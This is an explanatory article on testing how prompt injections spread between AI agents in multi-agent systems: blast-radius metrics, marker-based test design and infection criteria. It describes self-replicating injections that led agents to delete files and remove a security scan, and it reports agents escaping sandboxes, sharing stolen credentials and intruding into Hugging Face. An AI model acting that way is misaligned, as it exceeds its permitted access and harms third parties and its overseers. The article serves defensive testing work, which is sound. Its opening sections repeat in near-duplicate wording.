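# Measuring How Far a Compromise Spreads from One AI Agent in a Multi-Agent System

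## What blast radius means when the compromised component is an AI agent

The blast radius of an attack on an AI agent is everything the compromise reaches from that agent: other agents, their stored information, and the results of their joint work. Testers estimate it by deliberately compromising one agent in a test copy of the system. They plant a harmless marker (a recognisable phrase or instruction) where a real attack would go, and record where its effects appear.

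### Agents, sessions and injected instructions

A large language model takes in text and returns text. An agent is a large language model that works on a task by using tools in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, breaks the loop into three steps: plan how to make progress, act on the environment with the available tools, and observe the outcome. A program around the model, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions such as sending an email or editing a file, and returns the outcome to the model as text. In a multi-agent system, several agents read one another's messages, files or shared memory. Often one agent, the orchestrator, divides a job among sub-agents, which may delegate parts of their own work.

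An agent's context is the text that the model receives at each turn, including what the agent has read and done so far. The system clears the context at the end of each session (a single period of work). Anything that has to last longer goes into memory, which can be notes, files or a database that the agent reads again in later sessions. An instruction that reaches memory can therefore come back after the system has cleared the context.

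Prompt injection is text that an agent mistakes for instructions. The model receives the user's request, web pages, emails and messages from other agents all as text, and it has no reliable way to tell which to obey. OpenAI's explainer for users describes an attack that makes an agent with access to someone's email look for bank statements there and pass them to the attacker. In a multi-agent system, the attacker needs to reach only one agent directly, because the others read that agent's output as part of their job. *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* (Sharma, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents may assume data from their peers is truthful.

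### From networks to agents

The term "blast radius" originally meant the distance within which an explosion does damage. Network and cloud engineers use it to mean how much else is affected when one server fails or one password leaks. The standard ways to limit it are segmentation, which splits a network so that machines in one part cannot connect to those in another, and least privilege, which gives each account only the permissions its work requires. Both are designed for an intruder who moves through connections and credentials, which an administrator can list.

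Agents add a route that is harder to close, because a compromise can spread through a legitimate message. A firewall rule that lets one agent send summaries to another also lets through a summary with a malicious instruction hidden in it.

The *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide*, released on 28 May 2025 by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, includes blast radius as a test category for agents. Red teaming means simulating attacks on a system to find its weaknesses. The guide began as internal research at DistributedApps.ai and drew on a list of top threats to agents that Ken Huang, its lead author, had started with other contributors. The Alliance and the OWASP AI Exchange, a project of a software-security foundation, then adopted it as a joint effort.

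Section 4.6, "Agent Impact Chain and Blast Radius", covers one of the guide's twelve threat categories. The Alliance asks testers to introduce a simulated weakness, such as a stolen credential, into an agent with few privileges and track what spreads. They should then try to enter connected systems with that agent's credentials, forge messages between agents, and repeat the exercise from agents with different levels of privilege. Testers also check whether network segmentation and permission limits hold, whether each stage of a simulated chain reaction triggers an alert, and whether logs from different agents can be combined to find the source. They also quarantine the compromised agent, bring it back, and watch how it behaves.

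Section 4.6 is a useful list of things to try, but it falls well short of a measurement. The Alliance asks testers to track propagation without giving a criterion for when a second agent counts as compromised. The section also specifies no rate to calculate, no count of hops and no number of runs. The missing number of runs is odd, because the Alliance warns earlier in the guide that agents' outputs and actions can vary even with identical inputs. A tester who works through the section once and sees nothing spread has learned rather little, and two competent teams could follow it on the same system and reach opposite verdicts. Memory has its own category (section 4.8), where testers plant misleading entries and watch later sessions, so a team that stops at 4.6 can miss a compromise that outlives the session. The Alliance wrote the guide to help experienced testers find weaknesses, and put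 risk assessment out of scope.

### A formal definition

Two months later, Sharma and colleagues, including Huang, supplied some of the missing mathematics. They model the system as a set of agents and a set T of directed trust relations, where the pair (aᵢ, aⱼ) belongs to T if agent aⱼ accepts input from agent aᵢ. An attacker compromises one agent, a꜀, with an exploit ε. The set C(ε, a꜀) contains every agent compromised as a result, and the blast radius B is the number of agents in that set. B includes the starting agent, so B = 1 means that the compromise did not spread, and they call an attack successful only when B is greater than 1. The chain length L is the number of hops from the starting agent to the furthest one affected.

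Each link also has a pass-on probability pᵢⱼ, the chance that aⱼ fails to reject a malicious input from aᵢ. An agent with several compromised peers faces several such chances, and the formula combines them:

P(aⱼ ∈ C) = 1 − ∏ (1 − 1{aᵢ ∈ C} · pᵢⱼ), with the product running over every aᵢ that aⱼ trusts.

The term 1{aᵢ ∈ C} equals 1 if aᵢ is compromised and 0 if it is clean. A clean peer therefore contributes a factor of 1, and a compromised peer contributes 1 − pᵢⱼ, the chance that aⱼ withstands it. The product is the chance that aⱼ withstands every compromised peer, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one compromises aⱼ.

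As a hypothetical example, suppose a tester compromises an agent that reads mail. The compromise passes to a scheduling agent with probability 0.5 and to a research agent with probability 0.4. Each of these, if compromised, can pass it to a writing agent, the scheduler with probability 0.3 and the researcher with probability 0.5. If both are compromised, the writer's chance of being compromised is 1 − (0.7 × 0.5) = 0.65. Averaged over all four combinations of scheduler and researcher, weighted by their probabilities, it is 0.32. The average blast radius is then 1 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.32 = 2.22 agents. In 30% of runs, though, B is 1 because the scheduler and the researcher both withstand the attack and it never reaches the writer, so a single run could easily suggest that the system is completely safe.

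Sharma and colleagues call the formula idealized. It treats each compromised peer as an independent chance for the compromise to spread. Of the formula's idealizations, this one worries me least in a small system but matters most in a large one.

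## What blast radius means when the compromised component is an AI agent

The blast radius of an attack on an AI agent is everything the compromise reaches from that agent: other agents, their stored information, and the results of their joint work. Testers estimate it by subverting one agent in a test copy of the system. They plant a harmless marker (a recognisable phrase or instruction) where a real attack would go, and record where its effects appear.

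### Agents, sessions and injected instructions

A large language model takes in text and returns text. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the loop as planning, acting with the available tools, observing the outcome, and starting again. A program around the model, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions, such as sending an email or editing a file, and returns the results to the model as text. In a multi-agent system, several agents read one another's messages, files or shared memory. Often one agent, the orchestrator, splits up a job and assigns the pieces to sub-agents, which may delegate parts of their own work.

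An agent's context is the text that the model receives at each turn of the loop, and it holds what the agent has read and done so far. The system clears the context at the end of each session, a single period of work. Information that has to last longer goes into memory, which can be notes, files or a database that the agent reads again in later sessions. An instruction that reaches memory can therefore return after the session in which the agent first read it.

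Prompt injection is text that an agent mistakes for instructions. The user's request, a web page, an incoming email and a message from another agent all reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably tell which to obey. OpenAI's explainer for users describes an agent with access to someone's email that, after a successful attack, searches it for bank statements and sends them to the attacker. In a multi-agent system, the attacker needs to reach only one agent directly, because the others read that agent's output. *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* (Sharma, Kulkarni et al., 2025) points out that agents may assume a peer's data is truthful.

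### From networks to agents

The phrase "blast radius" comes from explosives, where it means the distance within which a detonation does damage. Engineers who run networks and cloud services use it to mean how much else is affected when one server fails or one password leaks. Their standard ways to limit it are segmentation, which splits a network so that a machine in one part cannot open connections to another, and least privilege, which gives each account only the permissions its work requires. Both are designed for an intruder who spreads by using connections and credentials, which an administrator can list.

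Agents add a route that is harder to close, because a permitted message can carry the compromise. A firewall rule that lets one agent send summaries to another also lets through a summary with a malicious instruction hidden in it.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, includes blast radius as a test category for agents in its *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide*, released on 28 May 2025. Red teaming means simulating attacks on a system to find its weaknesses. The guide began as internal research at DistributedApps.ai and drew on a list of top threats to agents that Ken Huang, the guide's lead author, had started. The Alliance and the OWASP AI Exchange, a project of a software-security foundation, then adopted it as a joint effort.

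Section 4.6, "Agent Impact Chain and Blast Radius", covers one of the guide's twelve threat categories. The Alliance asks testers to introduce a simulated weakness, such as a stolen credential, into an agent with few privileges and track what spreads. They should then try to enter connected systems with that agent's credentials, forge messages between agents, and repeat the exercise from agents with different levels of privilege. To test the defences, they check whether network segmentation and permission limits hold, whether an alert goes off at each step of a simulated chain reaction, and whether they can identify the source from the agents' combined logs. They also quarantine the compromised agent, bring it back, and watch how it behaves.

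This is a useful list of things to try, but it falls well short of a measurement. The Alliance asks testers to track propagation without giving a criterion for when a second agent counts as compromised. Section 4.6 also doesn't specify a rate to calculate, a count of hops or a number of runs. The missing number of runs is odd, because the Alliance warns earlier in the guide that agents' outputs and actions can vary even with identical inputs. A tester who works through the section once and sees no spread has learned little, and two competent teams could follow it on the same system and reach opposite verdicts. Section 4.8 covers memory separately and has testers plant misleading entries and watch later sessions, so a team that stops at 4.6 can miss a compromise that outlives the session. The Alliance wrote the guide to help experienced testers find weaknesses, and put risk assessment out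 of scope.

### A formal definition

Two months later, Sharma and colleagues, including Huang, supplied some of the missing mathematics. They start with a set of agents and a set T of directed trust relations, where (aᵢ, aⱼ) is in T if agent aⱼ accepts input from agent aᵢ. An attacker uses an exploit to compromise one agent, the entry point. C is the set of all agents that end up compromised, and the blast radius B is the number of agents in C. B includes the entry point, so B = 1 means the compromise did not spread. The chain length L is the number of hops from the entry point to the furthest affected agent.

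Each link also has a pass-on probability pᵢⱼ, the chance that aⱼ fails to neutralise a malicious input from aᵢ. An agent with several compromised peers faces several such chances, and one formula combines them:

P(aⱼ ∈ C) = 1 − ∏ (1 − 1{aᵢ ∈ C} · pᵢⱼ), with the product running over every aᵢ that aⱼ trusts.

The term 1{aᵢ ∈ C} equals 1 if aᵢ is compromised and 0 if it is clean. A clean peer contributes a factor of 1, and a compromised peer contributes 1 − pᵢⱼ, the chance that aⱼ withstands that peer. The product is the chance that aⱼ withstands every compromised peer, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one compromises it.

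As an invented example, suppose a tester compromises an agent that reads mail. A scheduling agent and a research agent both trust it, and the compromise spreads to them with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. A writing agent trusts those two, which can pass the compromise on to it with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5. If both are compromised, the writer's chance of compromise is 1 − (0.7 × 0.5) = 0.65. Its overall chance is 0.32, because in most runs at least one of them stays clean. The average blast radius, counting the mail agent, is 1 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.32 = 2.22 agents. In 30% of runs the blast radius is 1, because the scheduler and the researcher both withstand the attack and it never reaches the writer.

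Sharma and colleagues call the model idealized. The formula treats every compromised peer as an independent chance of compromise, a simplification that matters a good deal in large systems. If the writer has ten compromised peers, each with a 0.3 chance of compromising it, the formula yields 0.97. But if all ten pass on the same wording, and the writer's model either resists that wording or does not, the true figure stays at 0.3. Real systems probably fall somewhere between, and only test runs can show where. The formula also holds pᵢⱼ fixed, although the text changes as it passes between agents. Sharma and colleagues note that an agent that summarises its input may dilute an instruction, or may rephrase it into a form that slips past simple filters.

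An agent joins C when it enters an "unsafe or adversary-controlled state", for example by taking an unauthorised action. This definition doesn't make clear whether to count an agent that copies the injected text into a shared file but otherwise behaves normally. B also counts only agents, so it leaves out the poisoned file and the spoiled report. Sharma and colleagues propose composite security scores as well, but these have the same gaps as the metrics they combine.

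### Potential reach and realised spread

Potential reach is what a compromised agent could affect, which a tester can work out from permissions and connections alone, without running the system. Realised spread is what a compromise did affect when somebody ran the system.

In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) defines potential reach precisely. Each agent in a chain of delegation has a budget and a scope, which lists the resources and types of action open to it. Each resource has a weight between 0 and 1 for the damage its misuse would do. An agent's maximal blast radius is the set of resources in its scope whose weight fits its unspent budget. When an agent delegates, the infrastructure outside the model narrows the scope and carries over the budget already spent, so Muruaga can prove that the maximal blast radius never grows from one delegation step to the next. An attacker who takes over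 a sub-agent deep in the chain can do no more damage than that sub-agent's scope and remaining budget allow.

The bound is attractive because it holds no matter how easily the model can be manipulated. Muruaga's evaluation removes that factor from the test by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into the run after the agent's first legitimate call. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark, data theft succeeded in 75–100% of cases without the controls and in none with them. The controls also reduced the share of work completed by 8.6 to 13.9 percentage points across two settings.

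But the bound limits which resources can be reached, not how many agents follow an instruction. It also applies down the chain of delegation, while results travel back up. Suppose a sub-agent that may read only one folder returns its findings to an orchestrator with wider permissions. If the orchestrator follows an instruction hidden in those findings, the damage is limited only by the orchestrator's own bound. Muruaga's baseline assumes one compromised party, trustworthy infrastructure and an attacker who cannot act across sessions. A spreading compromise puts the first assumption in doubt, and a poisoned memory puts the last in doubt. The bound also doesn't protect the quality of permitted work, so an agent allowed to write the quarterly report can write a false one without exceeding its scope.

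By measuring realised spread over repeated runs, a tester can learn how often a compromise moves and which links carry it, and can compare two designs with identical permissions. The tester cannot find the worst case this way. Sharma and colleagues define the attacker's goal as the largest blast radius over all entry points and all exploits, but any test samples only a few of each. If nothing spreads in a run, the reason may be a sturdy design, a weak marker, or luck.

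The two also check each other. If a marker turns up in an agent that the permission map shows as unreachable, the map is wrong. Such errors occur in practice. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes how agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation left their sandbox in July 2026 through a previously unknown software flaw and intruded into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No injection spread from agent to agent in that account, but a tester who had estimated potential reach from the sandbox's intended limits would have underestimated it.

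### Why anyone needs the number

Spread matters because training does not stop every injection. OpenAI argues in its guidance on designing agents that filtering inputs is not enough and that the design should limit the impact of manipulation even when some attacks succeed. *Prompt injection научилась размножаться через письма, файлы и комментарии к коду* (Antipov, 2026) cites a check of eleven popular agents, in which ten were vulnerable to at least some scenarios with malicious instructions in ordinary project files. Anyone who deploys several agents together therefore has to decide which of them may write to shared files, whether they share one memory, and where a person must approve an outgoing message. Each restriction costs money or makes the system less useful, and nobody can tell which ones are worthwhile without figures on spread.

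There is now evidence that a prompt injection can make its target repeat it. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI published the post *Self-replicating prompt injections exist*. The finding dates from 27 June, according to Cross, and came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker, which OpenAI describes as a model that sends a prompt, observes how the target responds, and tries again. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) quotes the post as saying that the copying emerged during adversarial training of GPT-5.6. It emerged only after OpenAI gave the attacker an additional objective, that the injection must also induce the target to repeat it in a public output channel.

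In the simplest example, a user asked an assistant to answer an email and book a training session. The email contained formatting rules, including one to quote the whole message in the reply. The agent complied, so its reply carried the rules to the next reader, human or agent. In a second example, a fake system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. In a third, a forged note of the kind agents use to summarise long sessions led an agent to remove a security scan from a build script. The email and file-system cases used research models based on GPT-5.4-mini. A multi-step case on the messaging service Slack targeted GPT-5.5, and its "hops" were messages that a single agent read in turn, not transmissions between agents.

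This evidence has considerable limits. Every tool call was simulated, and OpenAI saw no impact outside training and evaluation. Cross notes that the published examples show one agent reproducing the injection, but none follows it through a second agent and a third. Each example is also a single success found by an optimised attacker, so together they show that the behaviour exists but not how common it is. OpenAI now trains its models against self-copying and expects future ones to be more robust.

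To measure blast radius, a tester needs four quantities: how often one interaction infects another agent, how many hops the compromise travels, how long it persists into later sessions, and how much it corrupts the final task. In practice, one can be high while another is low. An agent may take up every injection it meets and still infect no others because no other agent reads its output. Sharma and colleagues observe that in a densely connected system, even a small pass-on probability can produce a large blast radius. A chain that ends after one hop may leave a line in shared memory that starts another chain the following week, which a hop count taken within one session would miss. Damage also need not increase with spread. The agent that deleted the reports folder did serious harm before any other agent read its output, whereas the quoted email could pass through a dozen assistants and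 leave every appointment correctly booked.

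## Setting up the test and deciding which agents count as infected

Before measuring any of these quantities, a tester needs an isolated copy of the system, a record of what each agent reads, and a written rule for when an agent counts as infected. The rule deserves the most thought because changing it can affect the result more than changing the model does.

### Building the test system

The copy should have the same agents, prompts, tools and permissions as the real system, but contain invented data and have no route to real mailboxes, customers or the internet, so that the marker can't reach outsiders. The runs should also be isolated from each other, because a file left over from run 3 can expose an agent in run 4 to a marker that nobody planted in that run. Every run should therefore start from the same saved state, with clean memories.

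Agents in separate containers (isolated environments, each with its own files) can still have a network path between them. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 public setups for evaluating agents. One was mini-SWE-agent, a program for running coding agents, which starts its containers without giving each its own network. On the researchers' machine, two containers landed on the same default network. The researchers ran a small service in one and read it from the other, and three freshly generated markers arrived intact. An earlier read attempt, made before the transfer, had failed, and the receiving container held no copy of the file. Switching off the receiver's network closed the path. The researchers supplied the address themselves, so the probe shows that the path exists but not whether an agent would find it.

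The contact map records what each agent reads from each of the others. The tester drafts it from the system's design, which specifies which agents message which others and which files and memories they share, and then adds any unintended channels. Wu and colleagues found that in some web-browsing benchmarks, each session has its own browser but uses the same application and account settings, so an object that one session saves there may be accessible to another. In a scoring step of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, separate attempts reused one workspace and could overwrite each other's results. Saved objects can also connect runs that never overlap in time. To test a suspected channel, the tester can write a fresh marker at one end and try to read it at the other.

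This map shows potential reach. After the runs, the logs supply a second one, showing which reads took place.

A hypothetical test has six agents, A to F. B and C read what A writes, D reads what B writes, and E and F read what D writes. No agent reads what C, E or F write. The tester runs the same task 20 times with the marker seeded in A and 20 times without it.

The marker should stay recognisable after an agent has reworded it, and be unlikely to turn up by chance. In the invented test, it is an instruction to end every piece of work with a meaningless reference code and to ask the next reader to do the same. Using a new code for each run makes leftovers from earlier runs immediately obvious.

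The tester can put the marker in a document that the seeded agent will read, or write it into the agent's standing instructions. Using a document tests how an attack gets in as well as how it spreads, but the seeding can fail. In the larger simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of personal assistants whose users exchange files, 4 of the 36 agents chosen as starting points never took up the attack. Using standing instructions is more reliable, but it doesn't test how the attack gets in. With either method, testers should count failed seedings separately from chains that started and then stopped.

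A harmless marker will tend to overstate how far a harmful instruction would spread, because models often resist harmful instructions more than harmless ones. *Share-Borne AI Virus* repeats its main experiment with planted goals that were all security threats, such as weakening a security control. The share of runs in which at least one assistant took up the goal fell from 80% to 56% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 78% to 64% for Kimi-K2.6, but only from 100% to 94% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Mind Viruses* that Claude Haiku 4.5 agents adopted a devotion to whales but resisted a belief in AI supremacy.

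A single plain marker, by contrast, will probably spread less than carefully tuned text. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tuned its text separately for each model, which took 109 trial runs for GPT-OSS-120B and 4,002 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

The test needs the clean control because some apparent damage happens without any compromise. Wu and colleagues gave agents legitimate tasks and still recorded prohibited actions in up to 5% of them. Failed tasks are much more common. In *MASTRIKE* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), simulated teams of agents for finance, software engineering and customer management completed only 65–72% of ordinary tasks on average, depending on the model, with no attacker present. With only seeded runs, a tester could easily blame the marker for those failures.

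During every run, the harness should log each read and write with the time, the agent and the exact version of the text, and save each agent's memory whenever it changes. Recording the version matters because an agent that read a file before the marker was added was not exposed to it. The read logs are also needed to distinguish agents that resisted the marker from those that never encountered it. The larger simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus* ended with 42 uninfected agents. According to the logs, 17 of these had read at least one infected document without taking up the attack, and 15 of the 17 ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. The other 25 had read no document known to carry the attack, so the fact that they stayed uninfected is not evidence that the model resists it.

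### Which agent to seed

In the invented test, the marker could reach all five other agents from A, three from B (D, E and F), two from D, and none from C, E or F. The average over the six starting points is 10/6, or about 1.7 agents, which doesn't match the count for any of them.

A map of connections can predict that much. It cannot show how heavily the rest of the system relies on a particular agent's work, and Xu and colleagues measured something close to this. Their teams are hierarchies, with an orchestrator at the top, group coordinators below it and specialists at the bottom. Several agents check each sensitive action independently. The researchers scored each agent with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the credit for a joint result:

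φᵢ = Σ over C of [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

Here C is a group of compromised agents that does not include agent i, n is the number of agents, and v(C) is the share of attacks that succeed when the attacker controls C. The difference on the right is how much the success rate rises when agent i joins the group. The fraction is a weight that gives every group size the same total influence. The researchers could test every combination for the finance team, which has six agents open to attack, but worked from a sample for the larger teams.

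Most agents had a value near zero, and a few accounted for most of the attacker's success, but which few depended on the task. An agent that retrieves transactions, for example, was critical in payment work and mattered little elsewhere. A tester who seeds one agent on one task therefore learns about that agent on that task, and should not expect the result to hold for the whole system.

The result doesn't transfer directly to a test with one seeded agent, though. The main attacks compromised two agents together, never including the agent that held the target tool, and counted as successful if the system used that tool, regardless of how many agents had gone along. The 61.8% success rate that Xu and colleagues report against teams running Claude Opus 4.7 is also for pairs. Suppose two agents check a payment, and an attack never succeeds if the attacker controls neither, succeeds 10% of the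 time if the attacker controls one, and 90% if both. Each agent's Shapley value is 45 points, the average of the 10 points it adds when compromised first and the 80 it adds when compromised second. A tester who seeds them one at a time would measure a 10% success rate for each and might call both harmless.

Two other experiments give more direct evidence on how an agent's position affects spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that far fewer agents took up the idea when the seeded agent could message only a single go-between than when it could message everyone. In the larger simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the three agents that infected the most others were each the most widely read agent in their run.

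Testers should report the result for each entry point and name the worst. In the invented test, an average would hide A's result. The worst case alone would hide the fact that seeding C, E or F threatens no other agent, which helps in deciding where to spend money on protection. The worst starting point may also be one that no outsider can write to, while an agent with a smaller reach reads strangers' email all day. Even if all six entry points had the same true rate, the highest of the six measured rates would probably exceed it, so the tester should run the apparent worst again and report the new figure. Testing all six at 20 runs each takes 120 seeded runs for a single task. A tester who cannot do that many should start with the agents that read outside text and the ones that most other agents read, and list the agents left out.

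### What counts as infected

A tester can choose among at least five criteria, each with its own way of going wrong.

| The agent counts as infected if it… | Evidence | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| saw the marker | a logged read of text that contains it | counts agents that ignored it |
| repeats it | the marker in the agent's messages or files | counts quotations and warnings |
| stores it | the marker in the agent's memory | misses agents that act and write nothing down |
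| would pass it on | the marker and the instruction to spread it, in memory or output | requires a guess about later behaviour |
| acts on it | a logged action that the marker asked for | misses agents that have not yet had the chance |

An agent can meet a later criterion without meeting the earlier ones. In one transcript from *Mind Viruses*, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent found self-spreading instructions in its configuration file. It refused to follow them, described them to its partner as a warning, and recorded the incident in its memory. A search for telltale phrases could easily flag both the message and the memory, although the agent had behaved as its owner would want.

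*Share-Borne AI Virus* shows how much the choice can matter. The researchers built 36 simulated workflows, in settings from customer support to household planning, with 3 to 12 people in each. Every person had an assistant with a private memory. The assistants could not message each other, and only read, wrote and edited files as their users asked, over 10 to 20 time steps. At the start, one document contained the attack. The researchers ran every workflow twice with each of four models, using the same model for all the assistants in a run. They call an assistant goal-infected if its memory keeps the planted goal, and fully infected if its memory also keeps enough of the spreading instructions to spread the attack further.

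| Model | Goal-infected | Fully infected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 32% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 37% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 71% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the most susceptible model by 13 points under the looser criterion. Under the stricter one, it falls 27 points, to just behind GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers attribute the drop to agents often keeping the goal but rewording the instruction to spread it.

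The ratio between the two figures is not fixed. When the researchers used only security-threatening goals, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's two figures were 91% and 89%. They write that every measure stayed level or fell under those goals, but in their own results, full infection rose for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. In larger simulations with 30 agents, the two counts differed by at most two agents in any run.

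All of these figures also depend on a service the attacker controlled. The planted text told assistants to send each new file to that service, which put a fresh copy of the attack back into the file. In a separate test without the service, on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the attack fully infected 21% of assistants. The researchers recorded only full infection in that test, so the number of assistants that kept only the goal is unknown. Testers can avoid this problem by saving enough data to score every run by all five criteria, whichever one they report as the main result.

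Papadopoulos and colleagues judged infection by what agents wrote in their memory files. Six agents worked through a shared list of coding tasks for 30 turns each. One of them started with an ideology in its standing instructions and could only message the others. At the end, the researchers warned the agents that their context was about to disappear and gave them one last turn to write in their memory files. A judge model then scored each file from 0 to 3 using guidelines written for that ideology. An agent counted as infected only if its file scored 3, which required the file to show the agent clearly advocating the ideology.

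The researchers also considered two other measures. Scores based on the whole transcript were noisy because agents sometimes played along in messages to each other without really adopting the idea. Questioning agents after the session failed with some models, which reacted to the sudden switch from working to answering questions.

Judging infection by the memory file was sensible, but it can give misleading results. The warning encourages agents to write things down, so the score may overstate what they would have kept unprompted. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote nothing to memory when the ideology was AI welfare, apparently because it lacked the ability, and this criterion makes such an agent look immune.

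The same researchers needed a different criterion for their other experiment, a long chain of brief meetings between pairs of agents. In the part that tested ideologies, an agent counted as infected if its files held anything likely to spread further, even if the original idea was gone. In some chains the infection rate held up while the content drifted. One message that began by praising American dominance became a note about the agents' dependence on Linux. The criterion suited the researchers because they wanted to observe that drift, but a tester checking whether a specific malicious instruction survives would need to count late agents that held only the drifted content as clean.

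The most useful criterion for measuring spread is usually whether the agent would pass the marker on, because an agent that stores a goal but never transmits it ends the chain. To measure damage, it is usually whether the agent acts on the goal. Testers should write down their criterion before the first run so that they don't later choose whichever one makes the system look better.

### Checking the judge

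Most of these criteria need someone to read a great deal of text, and in practice a language model does the reading. Its errors distort low rates the most. Let t be the true share of infected agents, f the share of clean agents that the judge wrongly flags, and m the share of infected agents that it misses. The share it reports is t(1 − m) + (1 − t)f. Solving for t gives

t = (reported share − f) / (1 − f − m).

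With f at 5% and m at 10%, a reported 60% corresponds to a true 65%, which hardly matters, but a reported 10% corresponds to a true 6%.

The clean control gives a first estimate of f. In the invented test, 20 clean runs of six agents produce 120 agent records with no marker, and a judge that wrongly flags one clean agent in twenty would report about six infections among them. But clean runs contain no refusals or warnings about the marker, which are the texts a judge is most likely to misread. The tester should therefore also read by hand a sample of agents that met the marker and appear to have rejected it. Even if the judge made no errors on a sample of 50, its true error rate on such agents could still be almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence.

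*Share-Borne AI Virus* found no errors in a hand audit of its judge. Yet 14 of 54 agent-written memories that the judge had labelled clean contained the complete planted text. The judge was labelling whether the agent had written the content during the current interaction, so it labelled text from earlier interactions as clean. These labels are reasonable for finding when an agent was infected, but they are a poor guide to which agents still carry the attack. An audit that checks whether labels follow the instructions can miss that the instructions measure the wrong thing.

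Logged actions leave less to interpretation. In a benchmark of 20 scenarios by Wu and colleagues, an agent is told to continue a half-finished job in which its predecessor was about to do something prohibited. A service that the agent cannot tamper with records every action. The researchers count harm only if the agent itself makes the exact prohibited call, whatever it writes about its intentions. They exclude crashed runs rather than counting them as safe. Across four model setups, agents made the prohibited call in 40–95% of scenarios.

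An agent that agrees with the attack and persuades three others but does nothing itself would count as clean on such a record. Wu and colleagues also warn that a run without harm is not necessarily a recovery, because it may have timed out or ended in a failed attempt. A tester with a harmless marker can use the same method by including an instruction in the marker to do something that leaves a trace, such as creating an empty file named after the run's code. The judge then only has to assess the agents that created no file.

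### Tracing who infected whom

In the invented test, D reads only B, so if D becomes infected, either B infected it or the contact map is missing a channel. Tracing is rarely that easy in real systems. For its larger simulations, *Share-Borne AI Virus* defines an agent's time of infection as the first step at which the agent saved the planted goal to memory or wrote an infected document. The source is the last thing the agent read before that step that came from an already infected agent or from a starting document.

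The rule is plausible because agents usually became infected on first exposure. Of the 286 agents infected after the starting agents, 256 had read no document known to be infected before the one that infected them. The researchers could also check 24 links directly because the judge had examined the source document, and in 23 of them the document was infected. That is a good result, but the sample is small compared with the 318 infected agents in the 12 simulations. A few agents had no identifiable source.

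The rule is only a guess when an agent reads several infected documents in quick succession. One remedy is to block a single link, such as the one from B to D, and repeat the runs. If D still becomes infected as often, B was not the main source.

### Why a head count does not show transmission

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face looks at first like a very large outbreak. Wu and colleagues cite an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, that found roughly 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board and about 700 taking part in the attack. These counts alone do not establish that 58% of the agents exposed to the plan became infected.

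OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several common causes that could lead many agents to the same behaviour without one persuading another. The agents built their first board in May inside a service that supplies software packages. One agent left a note there asking for a file it needed, and others who were probing the same service found such notes and added their own. OpenAI had given these agents shared credentials for the service, so they all had access to it from the start. The agents that built a new board on 8 July had trained while the first one existed. They were also working on the same kind of evaluations, and agents in several runs inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions.

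Some agents also made the same discovery independently. On 9 July, one agent broke out of its sandbox into its host machine, and a second agent did the same later that night.

Information certainly passed between agents as well. On 10 July, one of them posted 14 Hugging Face users' credentials on the board, and a separate evaluation run later reused another credential that agents had shared there. But the totals don't show how many of the 700 would have joined anyway. If each of the 1,200 had decided independently, with a 58% chance of joining, the expected number would also be about 700, with a standard deviation of 17. An idea that spread from a single agent could also produce that total, as could a training flaw shared by most of them.

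The denominator is also a problem because it includes only agents that took part in the board. It leaves out any that never found the board, and an agent already looking for a shortcut was probably more likely to find it.

A test for transmission would need agents that began without the plan, a log of what each had read before it joined the attack, and matching runs on the same tasks with the board switched off. If nearly as many agents attacked Hugging Face without the board, contagion would explain very little of the incident.

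## The infection rate per interaction

In the invented six-agent test, the tester seeds A and runs the task 20 times. B, C, D, E and F each read one piece of another agent's work per run, for a total of 100 reads by clean agents. The text contains the marker in 40 of those reads, and the reader becomes infected in 30. The infection rate is 30% if the tester divides by all 100 reads and 75% if the tester divides by only the 40 that could have infected the reader. Either figure is defensible, but readers need to know the denominator to interpret it.

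### What to divide by

Dividing infections by all messages or reads gives the risk per interaction in ordinary traffic. This rate is the easiest to collect, but also the easiest to lower without reducing the spread. If each agent in the invented test also read one harmless file per run, the total would rise to 200 reads and the rate would fall to 15%, although the marker would infect just as many agents.

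Dividing infections by exposures, meaning reads of infected content, gives the chance that an agent takes up the marker from one exposure. Harmless traffic does not affect this rate.

Dividing by pairs of connected agents gives the chance that the marker crosses a particular link during a run. In the invented test this is 30% again, because each of the five links carries one read per run. This chance will be higher when agents read the same colleague's work several times. If a reader read infected text three times, with an independent 75% chance of picking up the marker each time, the marker would cross the link with probability 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%.

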